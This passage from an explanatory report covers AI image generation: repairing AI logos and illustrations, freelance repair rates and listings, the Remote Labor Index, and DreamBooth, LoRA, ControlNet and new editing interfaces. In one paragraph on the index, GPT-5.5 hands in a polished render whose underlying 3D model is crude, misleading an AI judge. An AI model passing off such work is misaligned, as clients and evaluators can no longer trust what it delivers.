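Designers avoid this by supplying logos as vector files, which describe shapes by their outlines. A typical piece of outline is a cubic Bézier curve, defined by four points:

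$B(t) = (1-t)^3 P_0 + 3(1-t)^2 t\,P_1 + 3(1-t)t^2 P_2 + t^3 P_3$

As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $B(t)$ moves along the curve from $P_0$ to $P_3$, while $P_1$ and $P_2$ determine how it bends. To make the logo 40 times wider, a program multiplies all four points by 40, and the curve keeps its exact shape. The machines that cut vinyl letters for signs and vans also need outlines to follow, which a grid of pixels doesn't contain.

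Most drawing programs can automatically trace a pixel image into curves. This works well for flat colours with clean edges, so a tidy AI logo may need only tracing and new lettering in a proper typeface. It works badly for fuzzy edges, because the program can't distinguish deliberate curves from wobbles and traces both. Enlarging the image with AI software first may smooth the edges, but it won't reliably turn garbled letters into the café's name. Somebody then has to decide what the shapes should be and effectively redraw the logo.

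Clients can avoid some of this by using a different tool. Adobe Illustrator has generated vector graphics from text prompts since 2023, and the design service Recraft also produces them. Language models can write SVG, a common vector format, directly because an SVG file is text. But a vector file may be unusable because it contains hundreds of overlapping fragments where a designer would have drawn one wheel, or because it only wraps a pixel image. It is unclear how often these tools produce a logo that a designer would accept without redrawing.

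Qwen-Image-Layered, which Alibaba released in December 2025, splits a picture into transparent layers, so a user can move one object without leaving a hole behind it. But each layer still consists of pixels, so the tool would help an environment designer with a misplaced tower more than a café owner with a sign.

### What repair pays

Repair jobs pay less than ordinary commissions, according to TechSpot. Kiesha Richardson, a freelance writer quoted by Al-Sibai, says this is because companies assume that cleaning up AI text is easier and quicker than writing, although it often takes her as much mental effort. The same seems to happen with pictures. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (2026) cites a Guardian example in which a client offered Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI illustrations for a children's book,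 expecting each to take about 15 minutes. Van Linda, who charges $65 an hour, turned the job down.

If each of the 15 pictures had taken 15 minutes, as the client estimated, the job would have taken 3.75 hours and the $500 would have come to $133 an hour, about twice Van Linda's usual rate. But another freelancer in the same report, Nathan McConnell, spent two to three hours in Photoshop on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck of roughly 100 images, whose figures had extra fingers and in one case two left feet. At that speed, 15 illustrations would take 30 to 45 hours. The client's $500 would then come to between $11 and $17 an hour, while Van Linda's usual rate would bring the bill to between $1,950 and $2,925. The client and the illustrator may therefore have disagreed more about how long the job would take than about the hourly rate.

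Van Linda also told NBC that fixing AI art is often more work than starting from a blank canvas. He and Carstens were giving impressions rather than measured times, and freelancers have some interest in persuading clients that repairs are slow. Still, McConnell has told a client that a job was too sloppy to fix, and Van Linda stopped taking repairs in late 2025. He says people unhappy with their AI results have since come to him for hand-drawn pictures instead.

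Competition probably keeps prices down as well. The average project on the marketplace Freelancer.com attracted 54 bids, up 8% from the year before, according to the company's 2025 annual report. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours, but "AI-related" covers far more than repair, so the finding doesn't contradict what the repairers say.

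### How common repair work is

The Guardian obtained figures from three freelance marketplaces, which Search Engine Journal sets side by side:

| Marketplace | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer.com | Listings for correcting AI work | Up 87% from August 2025 to June 2026, "totaling 10,760" |
| Upwork | Jobs fixing AI output | Up 70% in a year |
| Fiverr | Searches for "AI cleanup" services | More than 20 times as many in 2026 as in 2023 |

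All three indicate an increase, but they measure different things over different periods. Graphic design was the most common category in Freelancer.com's count, ahead of video editing, proofreading and content writing.

The report doesn't make clear whether 10,760 is the total number of listings for the whole eleven months, which would be about 2,900 a quarter, or the number for June 2026 alone, which would be about 32,000 a quarter. For a rough comparison, TechRadar reports that Freelancer.com's jobs index for the second quarter of 2025 drew on more than 251,000 projects. Repair would therefore be about 1% of listings on the first reading and about 13% on the second. The lower figure seems more likely because repair work is still a novelty.

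Freelancer.com found these listings by searching for phrases such as "correct AI", "AI hallucination" and "AI error". A search for "AI error" might also pick up listings about crashed chatbots, and none of these phrases would find a client who writes "please clean up my logo". An increase in listings also doesn't show that generators are failing more often. If people made twice as many AI images over the same period, an 87% rise in repairs would mean that a slightly smaller share of images needed them.

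Freelance marketplaces also benefit from the claim that AI creates work for people. PeoplePerHour's *"AI Slop" Is Creating New Freelance Work* uses the NBC report to argue that businesses still need human experts, whom they can hire through PeoplePerHour. Upwork put the claim that AI "amplifies demand for human skills" in the title of one of its monthly hiring reports. Their counts may still be accurate, but the marketplaces are unlikely to publicise figures showing that AI reduces demand for freelancers. An independent study described by The Decoder found that listings for graphic designers and 3D modellers, across all design work, fell by 17% relative to manual-intensive jobs after image generators arrived in 2022. The new repair jobs may offset only a small part of that decline.

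A more basic problem is that repairers meet only the people whose pictures went wrong. Suppose 10,000 small businesses make logos with AI, and 100 of them hire someone like Carstens. Those 100 might be the only dissatisfied businesses, or there might be 5,000, with the other 4,900 putting up with a bad logo, fixing it themselves or giving up. The repairers would get the same 100 jobs in both cases, so they couldn't tell from experience which was true.

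Many people must be satisfied with their AI-generated images. *Why Hire a Designer When AI Can Create a Logo in Seconds?*, from Creativepool's design industry magazine, concedes that some jobs don't need a designer, such as a temporary identity for an internal project or a disposable mark for an event, which nobody enlarges to 2 metres. Surveys could reach both satisfied and dissatisfied users, but Adobe's asked creative professionals how much they edit AI output, not how often clients hire them to fix images other people generated.

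### Testing AI on real commissions

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* avoids part of this problem because its designers didn't wait for AI to fail at a job before choosing it. It describes 240 projects that experienced Upwork freelancers had already completed, in fields including graphic design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a program that can use software and work through a task by itself, gets the same brief and input files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

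At the launch in 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, which the company released in November. Its closest rivals in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. Some of the rise to 15.8% may have come from better test conditions. The budget per project rose from $30 at launch to $50 in July, or $150 for the most expensive model, and the July agents worked with a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

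Logos and advertising images were among the few things the first agents did well, which seems to conflict with Carstens's experience. One explanation is the selection problem, since a client with a good AI logo has no reason to contact her. Another is that the index gives the agent a professional brief. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client. It would be harder to satisfy someone who asks for "a logo for my café" and hopes to recognise the right one.

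The failures in the first round do resemble what repairers describe. Work of amateur quality affected 45.6% of the failed projects, missing or unfinished parts 35.7%, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files 17.6%. Another 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed its design from one view to the next. (A project could fail in more than one way.)

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, describes a project in which the client wanted a floor plan and realistic views of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive view, but it had used an image generator to make it, and the 3D model that the view was supposed to be based on was crude and untextured. Only someone who opened the model would notice. This may be why an AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%.

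The index mixes design with many other kinds of work, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for it, so the 41.3% score doesn't show what share of design commissions can now do without a designer. The agents had to finish without human help, so some of the rejected 58.7% might need only an hour of touching up rather than redoing from scratch. The research group Epoch AI, which includes graphic design among the tasks it tests from its own daily work, found similarly mixed results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65% of the marks on average in October, but in Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

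Repair work may not last if agents keep improving this quickly. One graphic designer in the Guardian's report expects AI to match her at logos and packaging within "another year or two". But repair work could also grow for a while if better tools lead more people to try making things themselves and even a small share of them get stuck.

### A count from video

Repair listings and the index don't measure how much material people generate and discard before they accept a result. Published counts are rare for still images, but one exists for a commercial film. The makers of Coca-Cola's 2025 holiday advertisement generated more than 70,000 video clips, according to press reports that November. The film lasts about a minute. Even if it had 60 shots, which would be very fast cutting, that would be more than 1,100 clips per shot, compared with about 30 images per environment in the GenTune studio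 trial.

The comparison is loose because a clip can fail through its movement as well as its appearance, and successive shots have to match. Many of the 70,000 were presumably refinements or alternatives rather than failures. But this production had specialists and a large company's budget, and it still relied on generating far more than it could use. By contrast, the client who offered Van Linda $500 hoped to pay for about four hours of work.

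## Fine-tuning a generator on a creator's own images

Kawa spent 72 hours making the style of 15 picture-book illustrations consistent, even though Midjourney had about 200 of Kawa's earlier works as references. The aim of fine-tuning is to make such corrections once, in the generator's weights, instead of in every picture.

Fine-tuning is most useful for things that are hard to describe in words, such as a character, a product or a personal style. Suppose the café owner wants a picture of the red bicycle that has stood outside the café for years, with its dented mudguard and patched saddle. A longer description helps only up to a point. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to get Google's Imagen model to draw a particular clock. Their prompt described its retro style, yellow body, white face and the yellow number three on the right. Imagen drew a similar clock but did not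 reproduce the original.

### DreamBooth

DreamBooth is a method for teaching a diffusion model to draw one subject from three to five photographs. For the bicycle, it would work like this:

1. The owner photographs the bicycle a few times.
2. The owner picks a rare word that means almost nothing to the model, here written V. An ordinary word such as "special" already has a meaning, which the model would have to unlearn. A random string of letters may not work either, because the text encoder can split it into single letters that have associations of their own.
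3. Every photograph gets the caption "a V bicycle".
4. The original model makes up to about 1,000 pictures for the plain prompt "a bicycle".
5. Training continues for about 1,000 steps on the photographs and the generated pictures together. This took Ruiz and colleagues about five minutes on one data-centre chip.

Afterwards the owner can ask for "a V bicycle against a whitewashed wall".

The word "bicycle" in the caption lets the model use what it learned about bicycles in earlier training, including how they look from angles missing from the photographs. In a test on five subjects, Ruiz and colleagues compared the generated images with real photographs using DINO, an image-recognition network that gives similar pictures similar lists of numbers. The similarity was 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they called a backpack a "can", some of the generated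 backpacks were cylindrical.

The generated pictures in step 4 are there to stop the model from forgetting what other bicycles look like. Training minimises the average of

$\|\hat{x}(x_t, c) - x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat{x}(x'_t, c') - x'\|^2$

leaving out some weights for the level of noise. In the first term, $x$ is a photograph of the owner's bicycle, $x_t$ is the same photograph spoiled with noise, $c$ is the encoded caption "a V bicycle", and $\hat{x}$ is the model's guess at the clean picture. The second term is the same for a generated picture $x'$ with the caption "a bicycle". The number $\lambda$, which Ruiz and colleagues set to 1, determines how much the second term counts.

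Without the second term, the plain noun also starts to take on the new meaning. In a test with 15 subjects, pictures made with the rare word had a similarity of 0.712 to the real photographs. Pictures meant to show random members of the same class scored 0.664, so a picture of an ordinary dog resembled the trained dog almost as closely as a picture meant to show that dog. Adding the second term reduced the score for random class members to 0.493, but it also slightly reduced the score for the subject itself, to 0.684.

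### LoRA

DreamBooth as first published changes every layer of the model, so each bicycle or character needs its own full copy of the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the trained part much smaller. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it for language models but expected it to work for any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Image generators have many such layers, and people now widely use LoRA with them.

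Call the layer's original weights $W$. Training leaves $W$ alone and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$:

$W' = W + BA$

If the layer takes in 1,280 numbers and puts out 1,280, then $W$ has $1{,}280 \times 1{,}280 = 1{,}638{,}400$ weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ is 8 by 1,280 and $B$ is 1,280 by 8, so training adjusts $2 \times 8 \times 1{,}280 = 20{,}480$ weights, 1.25% of the number in $W$.

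The saving comes from restricting the update. $A$ condenses the 1,280 incoming numbers into eight, and $B$ expands those eight back to 1,280. The update in each layer can therefore depend on only eight features of the input, which may be enough for a bicycle. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before at the beginning of training.

A LoRA file contains only the small matrices. Storing only these cut the size of each adapted version of the language model GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, though anyone using the file still needs the original model. The owner could keep one file for the bicycle and another for the menu's drawing style, and add or remove either. DreamBooth and LoRA can be used together, because DreamBooth specifies the pictures and captions to train on and LoRA specifies which numbers to change.

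### Preparing, training and testing

Commercial services now do the technical part. Adobe opened its custom models to the public as a beta in March 2026. According to PetaPixel's *You Can Now Train Adobe’s AI on Your Own Unique Photographic Style* (2026), the company describes them as "optimized for ideation" in character, illustration and photographic style. Images for trying out ideas don't have to meet the standard of a finished product shot.

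The creator still has to prepare the training set. Adobe's *Create and train custom models* calls for 10 to 30 images that vary in the ways the creator wants the results to vary, such as viewpoint or background. The software writes a caption for each image, and the creator checks and corrects it. A model of a specific subject also needs a "Concept ID", a unique name that appears in every caption and later prompt, similar to DreamBooth's rare word. The creator then reviews the tags, deals with any images the software has flagged, and confirms that they have the rights to the training images. Training takes between 30 minutes and several hours.

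After training a model, the creator has to test it. Adobe charges 500 credits to train a model and 20 for each image made with it, so 25 test images cost as much as the training. Creators can't retrain a finished model, so if the tests reveal a bad caption or a missing viewpoint, they have to train a new one. Two rounds of training with 25 test images each would cost 2,000 credits. Adobe automatically checks the images before training and recommends a score of at least 85. It also recommends a separate model for each style or character, so an illustrator with four recurring characters would repeat the whole process four times.

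Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends mostly on how many pictures the creator needs. In a hypothetical case where preparing and testing a model takes six hours and saves 20 minutes of correction per picture, the creator recovers that time after 18 pictures. The café owner needs only one picture, so repainting the mudguard makes more sense.

### Common failures

**Overfitting.** A model trained for too long on a few photographs starts to reproduce them, showing the bicycle from the same angles and in the same light regardless of the prompt. Ruiz and colleagues saw this most when the prompt resembled the setting of the original photographs.

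**The subject and its surroundings merge.** If the bicycle stands in front of a green door in every photograph, the model has no way to determine whether V means the bicycle or the bicycle with the door. According to a 2024 guide from Adobe, the model memorises any large item in the training images and reproduces it in new ones. Varied backgrounds help. Captions that mention the door also help, because the model can then link the door to a word other than V. Subject and style can merge in the same way: if an illustrator trains a model only on drawings of cats, its bicycles may have catlike features.

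The setting can also alter the subject. In one of DreamBooth's published failures, a backpack changed colour to suit the setting in the prompt.

**The model stops following the prompt.** It may draw the right backpack but not the requested place. Ruiz and colleagues give the International Space Station and the moon as examples, and suggest that the original model was poor at generating such settings or that its training data rarely showed the subject and setting together. Overfitting makes this worse because the few training pictures influence the output more than the prompt does.

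Adobe warned in 2024 that a model trained on portrait-format images would cut off parts of the subject when generating square ones.

These failures make it hard to know when to stop training. If training stops too early, the generated bicycle only roughly matches the owner's, and if it goes on too long, the generator can't show the bicycle without the green door. The creator has to find the right stopping point by making pictures and looking at them.

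### ControlNet

A custom model may reproduce the owner's bicycle accurately and still put it in the wrong place. A drawing usually controls layout better than words or training. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, an added network that makes Stable Diffusion follow a guide picture. The guide can be an outline, a rough sketch, a depth map (which records how far away each point is) or a stick figure showing a pose.

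ControlNet leaves the original model's weights locked and makes a second copy of the part that encodes the picture. Only the copy learns. For a block of layers $F$ with weights $\Theta$, the output becomes

$y_c = F(x; \Theta) + Z_2\big(F(x + Z_1(c);\, \Theta_c)\big)$

where $x$ is the block's usual input, $c$ is the encoded guide and $\Theta_c$ are the copy's weights. The connecting layers $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ start with all their weights at zero, so the added term is zero at first and the model goes on making good pictures while it learns. During training, Zhang and colleagues left half the captions blank so that the copy would learn to interpret the guide without help from words.

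Each kind of guide needs its own ControlNet, but the creator can download one that is already trained. The café owner could sketch the bicycle from the side, low in the frame, with an empty area above. If the sketch settles three of the ten details in the earlier calculation (the angle, the position and the empty area), the chance of getting all ten right rises from 11% to $0.8^7$, or 21%, and the expected number of tries falls from about nine to about five.

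That assumes the model follows the sketch exactly, which it may not. Zhang and colleagues tested this by generating pictures from maps that label each region of a scene. They had detection software label the regions in each picture, then measured the overlap with the original map on a scale from 0 to 1. ControlNet's pictures scored 0.35, the best of the methods they compared. Real photographs scored only 0.58, so the software accounts for part of the shortfall, but the generated pictures still matched their maps less well than photographs did.

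A guide such as an outline also leaves out most of what the owner cares about, including the whitewash, the late sun and the dent in the mudguard. Without a prompt, the model may draw the wrong object from the outline. Zhang and colleagues show an ambiguous shape that the model turned into several different things. A creator can combine ControlNet with a fine-tuned model, which would supply the dent, but then has two more things to set up and adjust. At least one of the designers interviewed for GenTune already found such tools too technical.

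### User studies

Direct comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning seem to be scarce. The DreamBooth study comes fairly close. It compared DreamBooth with Textual Inversion, a method that leaves the model's weights alone and searches for the best possible "word", by adjusting the vector for one new word until the resulting pictures resemble the photographs. Seventy-two people gave 1,800 answers, and Ruiz and colleagues counted the majority verdict on each pair:

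| | DreamBooth preferred | Textual Inversion preferred | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the subject | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Match with the prompt | 81% | 12% | 7% |

If the unmodified model could already draw the owner's exact bicycle, and the owner just didn't know what to call it, a word found by computer should have worked nearly as well as retraining. It didn't, so fine-tuning probably lets the model produce new pictures as well as making it easier to get ones it could already produce. The evidence isn't conclusive, because one word can carry only limited information, and a longer description found in the same way might have done better.

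The ControlNet study doesn't include prompting either. Twelve people ranked the pictures that five sketch-based methods or settings made from 20 sketches, with 5 as the best rank. ControlNet averaged 4.28 for faithfulness to the sketch, and a simplified version of it came second with 4.09.

In *Enhancing AI Image-Generation*, Xie and Chen asked 11 people, most of them experienced with image-generation software, to reproduce 12 artworks using Stable Diffusion XL. Participants edited an automatic caption and could add any LoRA they liked. The comparison images used the same LoRA and settings with the unedited caption, so the study measures the value of editing the caption but not of using the LoRA.

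The 57 raters preferred the edited version for nine of the 12 artworks. Tossing a coin for each artwork would give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the overall result is suggestive at best. But votes on individual artworks were often lopsided, such as 41 to 5 in favour of editing one and 39 to 6 against editing another. Editing made little difference to style, which participants could get from a LoRA. It helped most with the structure of pictures showing a single figure, and even there only some phrases worked. Adding "headshot portrait" made the figure larger, but "slightly tilting her head up" had no visible effect. A pose guide would have been a more direct way to tilt the head.

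In a second task, participants restyled the same artworks with IP-Adapter, an add-on that allows a picture to be used as part of the prompt. They made two versions of each, and 52 other people compared these with the originals. In the published ratings, at least one version beat the original in five of 12 cases, although the figure in the paper's text is four. Line and brushwork made up 26% of the reasons for choosing an original but only 15% of those for choosing a participant's version. This is discouraging for an illustrator whose style consists largely of line, but the participants were trying to improve the pictures, not preserve anyone's style, and they were using an older model.

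### Whether reference images can replace fine-tuning

DreamBooth needed several photographs and a training run, but many 2026 models accept pictures along with the prompt and need no fine-tuning. *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) describes a demonstration that takes a single photo of a pet and places the animal at landmarks around the world. For one distinctive subject in a handful of pictures, including the pictures with the prompt is now probably a better choice than fine-tuning.

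In Google's *Nano Banana 2*, Raisinghani (2026) says that the model can keep up to five characters recognisable and 14 objects true to their originals within one workflow. But Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* sets a maximum of 14 images per prompt, so a user with a separate photograph of each character and object could not supply all 19 at once.

The announcement doesn't say how often the model succeeds at those numbers, and reliability matters more than the maximum. Suppose each character comes out recognisable 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five will be right in $0.95^5$, or 77%, of pictures, and every page of a 12-page story will be right the first time with probability $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. Regenerating or repairing the two or three bad pages is tolerable, but the author would also have to inspect 60 faces to find them.

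Google DeepMind's documentation for the model acknowledges that character consistency is "not always perfect" and that the model occasionally pastes part of an input picture into the result. This second fault looks much like overfitting, although no training has taken place. Google DeepMind warns on another page that blending several images may produce disjointed scenes. Independent tests by Xu and colleagues support this, since two of the weakest areas were story generation and background transfer, where a character has to stay the same while the surroundings change.

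These limits date from February 2026, and Google has since released a newer model. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that the new model began replacing the old one in Google's image editor on 16 November and is less likely to make unrequested edits. Reference images may therefore already work better than the February documents suggest.

Style is harder to convey than a subject. One drawing of a cat shows the illustrator's line and palette along with a cat, a cushion and a particular evening light, and the model has to infer which of these to copy. Thirty drawings of different things make the style easier to identify, because it is what they have in common. A user can supply several drawings as references, up to the model's limit, but fine-tuning can use more and doesn't require attaching them every time.

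Companies evidently still see demand for custom models. gen-ai.news' *Disney bets on Adobe's Firefly to create brand-safe AI models* (2026) reports that Disney and Adobe are developing some to meet Disney's standards for brand consistency and content safety. Their project doesn't show that custom models give better results than reference images would. Adobe isn't relying on custom models alone. In November 2026 it announced that users of its AI assistant could set characters and products once and apply them across every project, and it offers Nano Banana 2.1 and GPT Image 2.6 in the same product as its own models.

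Custom models also go out of date. A LoRA's $BA$ is a correction to one particular $W$, and generally won't work with a new model that has different weights and layers. The creator then has to train again or stay with the old model while other models get better at following prompts and preserving details. Well-chosen pictures remain useful as references for the new model or as training images for the next custom one.

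## Drawing, answering questions and editing a plan instead of rewriting prompts

Fine-tuning and reference images can show a generator which bicycle the café owner means, but to turn the bicycle round, the owner normally has to type another sentence. *A Design Space for Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) compares 51 systems that let people sketch, drag, brush or move sliders as well as type. Four research teams published user tests of such tools in 2026. One tool let people draw on the picture, one asked them questions, one gave them a plan to edit, and one turned their wishes into sliders. Each team tested its own tool, and only the team whose tool asked questions had more than 30 people in its main test.

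### Drawing on the picture

Park, George and colleagues (2026) compared typing with drawing in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*. The team, from BMW and several German universities, first watched seven professional designers mark up pictures on a tablet with no generator attached. The designers saw little difference between scribbles (rough shapes) and annotations (arrows, circles and short notes), so the team combined them in one pen mode in its prototype. In the text mode, people painted over a region with the mouse and typed an instruction, as in many commercial tools. A third mode let people use the pen, text or both.

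Seventeen professional designers and 13 design students used all three modes, in varying order. They were given a source picture and a target picture and had to make seven changes: add an object, reshape one, add a pattern, copy a feature from another object, and turn, resize and move objects.

The pen was faster than text for the last four. Turning an object took 16.9 seconds with the pen and 30.3 seconds with text. For the first three changes, there was no significant difference. Ratings also favoured the pen, and mostly favoured having both (higher numbers mean more of the quality named):

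| Average rating | Text | Pen | Either or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Effort | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Frustration | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Success in expressing the change | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

When people could choose between pen, text or both, their choice depended on the change they wanted to make. To add an object, 27 of the 30 combined the two, typically drawing where it should go and writing what it was. Eighteen used only the pen for patterns, and most drew arrows for turning and moving. Text was more useful for changing an object's shape, because many shapes have names, such as "double-decker bus". One participant would write "golden retriever" because the AI "knows what it looks like better than I can sketch".

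These results probably overstate the advantage of drawing. All seven changes were local, whereas participants said in interviews that they preferred text for changing the lighting, overall colour or a whole sky. The text mode also required two steps, painting and typing, which accounts for some of the 13 seconds. The recorded times exclude the 10 to 45 seconds that the generator needed after the participant submitted the request. Nobody scored the resulting pictures, so the study doesn't show whether drawing an arrow turned the object correctly more often than typing a sentence did.

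In this prototype, a language model interpreted the arrows, assigned the marks to one of seven types of change and wrote an instruction for the image model. Users didn't have to put the change into words, but the image model still worked from text. The tasks were of exactly those seven types, so the language model had an easier job than it would in ordinary use.

*VibeEdit* (2026) more directly trains an image editor to follow marks and short notes without a separate prompt. The editor has to follow the marks without leaving them in the finished picture. Users also have to know what the marks mean in each system. In VibeEdit, scribbling on an object removes it, while in the prototype by Park and colleagues, a scribble could be the outline of something to add, and a cross meant removal. *ScribbleEdit* (2026), a benchmark in which scribbles are the only input, warns that a model that misinterprets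 them will make edits nobody asked for.

Drawing reached a mass audience in September 2026, when OpenAI released Images 2.5. A user types "@Sketch" in ChatGPT and draws, for example, the layout of a room or the outline of an outfit. ChatGPT uses the drawing, along with any written description, as a guide for a complete image. Users can also now place comments on an image to direct an edit to one spot, combining a position with words much as the 27 designers did when adding an object. OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on how closely the model follows drawings or comments.

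### Answering questions

A pen is no help to a café owner who hasn't noticed that the wall's material matters. Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, the system that Wen and colleagues built, asks about such things before it makes the image. It chooses each question as follows:

1. A language model lists features that the request leaves open, such as the wall or the viewing angle.
2. The language model imagines a number of complete pictures that this user might want, all consistent with the answers so far.
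3. For each feature, the system estimates from these how likely each option is, and so how uncertain it is about the user's wish.
4. It multiplies the uncertainty by a weight for how much the feature matters to the picture, and asks about the feature with the highest result.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the options have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and the feature has weight $\alpha$, the value of the question is

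$-\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log_2 p_i$

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With invented numbers, the café owner's first question might come about like this:

| Feature | Probabilities of the options | Entropy | Weight | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | brick 0.4, whitewash 0.4, painted 0.2 | 1.52 | 0.9 | 1.37 |
| Viewing angle | side 0.9, oblique 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
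| Type of bell | three equally likely types | 1.58 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

The system asks about the wall rather than the viewing angle, which matters more but seems fairly obvious, or the bell, which is very uncertain but hardly matters. The owner then sees a picture for each kind of wall, all made with the same seed so that little else differs, and clicks on one or chooses "Other". As in the image-choosing experiment by Vafa and colleagues, the owner only has to recognise the right picture, but here the choice also adds "whitewashed wall" to a list of requirements that the owner can edit. A language model turns the list into a prompt.

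The method works less well for people with unusual wishes. Suppose the language model assigned a 95% probability to the owner wanting brick and 5% to whitewash. The entropy would fall to 0.29 and the value of asking to 0.26, so the system would ask about the viewing angle first and might never ask about the wall. The owner could still add whitewash to the list by hand, but only after thinking of it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's biases can affect the questions.

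They first tested the system on 29 professional design tasks, with a language model playing a user who had a detailed brief in mind. On the DreamSim measure, images from the original short prompts had an average similarity of 0.554 to the intended ones. Automatic rewriting without questions raised this only to 0.557, while questions that a language model chose without the formula raised it to 0.611 and the full method raised it to 0.621. Asking questions without the formula therefore produced about 85% of the full method's gain. The formula's additional gain was well within the margin of error, although it helped the system improve faster in the early rounds.

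The test with people had 128 participants, recruited online. Each came up with an idea for a design, such as a logo, a poster or a room, and had up to 15 minutes to produce it. Half used the question system and half wrote their own prompts. Participants then gave four ratings, each from 1 to 7, of how well the system helped them form, express and achieve their idea. The sum of these ratings, called "alignment", was 21.84 for the question group and 18.23 for the other group, a difference of 19.8%, or about 0.9 points per rating. Nobody other than the participants compared the pictures with the ideas.

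The 64 people who used the questions needed an average of 4.88 rounds of image generation to get a satisfactory result, compared with 8.06 for those writing prompts. But they also answered 676 questions, or between ten and eleven each on average, and every question came with its own example pictures. Ratings of workload didn't differ significantly between the groups. People found 53% of the questions useful, and some wished they could skip one or go back.

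### Editing a plan

In *RECOMPOSER*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Apple, describe reComposer, a system that also asks questions but then gives the user more controls. A language-model agent points out what the request leaves open and what it will assume by default. It then divides the picture into separate decisions, such as subject, composition, palette and style, each with its own editor. The café owner could drag the bicycle to the bottom of a layout, pick the red from a colour swatch and supply a photograph for the style.

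The user also sets how closely the image model should follow each decision. "Guide" lets the model reinterpret the decision, "Strong" means it should follow the decision closely, "Locked" means it should copy the decision as faithfully as possible, and "None" leaves the decision out. reComposer then compiles everything, including preview pictures, into one long prompt. Because "Locked" is only an instruction in that prompt, the model may not follow it.

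Eight professionals tried reComposer and an ordinary chat interface on a task from their own work, in sessions of about an hour. They included graphic designers, an art director, an account manager and a machine-learning engineer, all recruited within the researchers' organisation. They averaged 11.4 edits with reComposer and 4.8 in the chat, and six of the eight wanted to use reComposer at work.

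None of the eight used image generators for finished work. Four used them, mainly for brainstorming, then discarded the results and made the final picture by hand. One had to use the company's approved fonts and colours, and another had to match the style of company-owned characters. A visual designer said that generators can "get to 90% really quickly" but that the last 10% is very hard. The remark was about generators in general, but the study took place in 2026 and reComposer ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, from 2025 and 2026, so the complaint isn't based only on older models.

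The 90% is a figure of speech, but taking it literally shows why the last tenth could be much harder for a professional than for the café owner. If each repair has the earlier 2% chance of disturbing each good detail, the owner could fix one wrong detail out of ten without damage 83% of the time. A designer who checks 40 details and also starts at 90% has four to fix. Those repairs put 36, 37, 38 and then 39 good details at risk, so the chance that nothing breaks is $0.98^{150}$, or about 5%.

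Chat interfaces also led people to settle for whatever appeared first. The account manager asked for a staff-training scene between an employee and a customer, and the model filled in their faces, apparent ethnicity and uniforms. After that, the account manager made few substantial changes and described "just reacting to what it's already created". A marketing manager had enthusiastically described wanting a clay style before starting, but forgot to ask for it. The model produced a different style, which they did not correct until the researchers pointed it out.

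With reComposer, six participants caught assumptions of this kind before the image was made, but they didn't want to decide everything. The engineer, for example, answered questions about the audience and left the colours to the model.

The plan seems to help only when a person edits it. When Li and colleagues ran reComposer automatically on two standard benchmarks, one score didn't change and the other fell from 60.2 to 56.9, partly because placeholder text from the previews ended up in the final pictures.

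### Turning a wish into sliders

Even with a good plan, the generator has to remake the picture after each change, though some corrections don't require it. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) presents Atelier, an editor that translates a vague request into ordinary photo-editing adjustments.

If the user types "make the leaves pop", a language model analyzes the picture and suggests two controls, "Leaf contrast" and "Crisp detail", already set to plausible values. Moving the first slider from 100 to 128 raises the contrast from 20 to 49, brightens the whites and darkens the blacks. The user can also open the slider and change each of these settings separately. The controls stay on the screen, so the user can return to them later or apply them to another picture.

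These sliders work well for adjusting colour and light, but they can't add new content, such as a basket on a bicycle. For that, Atelier passes the selected region to an inpainting model, which carries the usual risks of inpainting.

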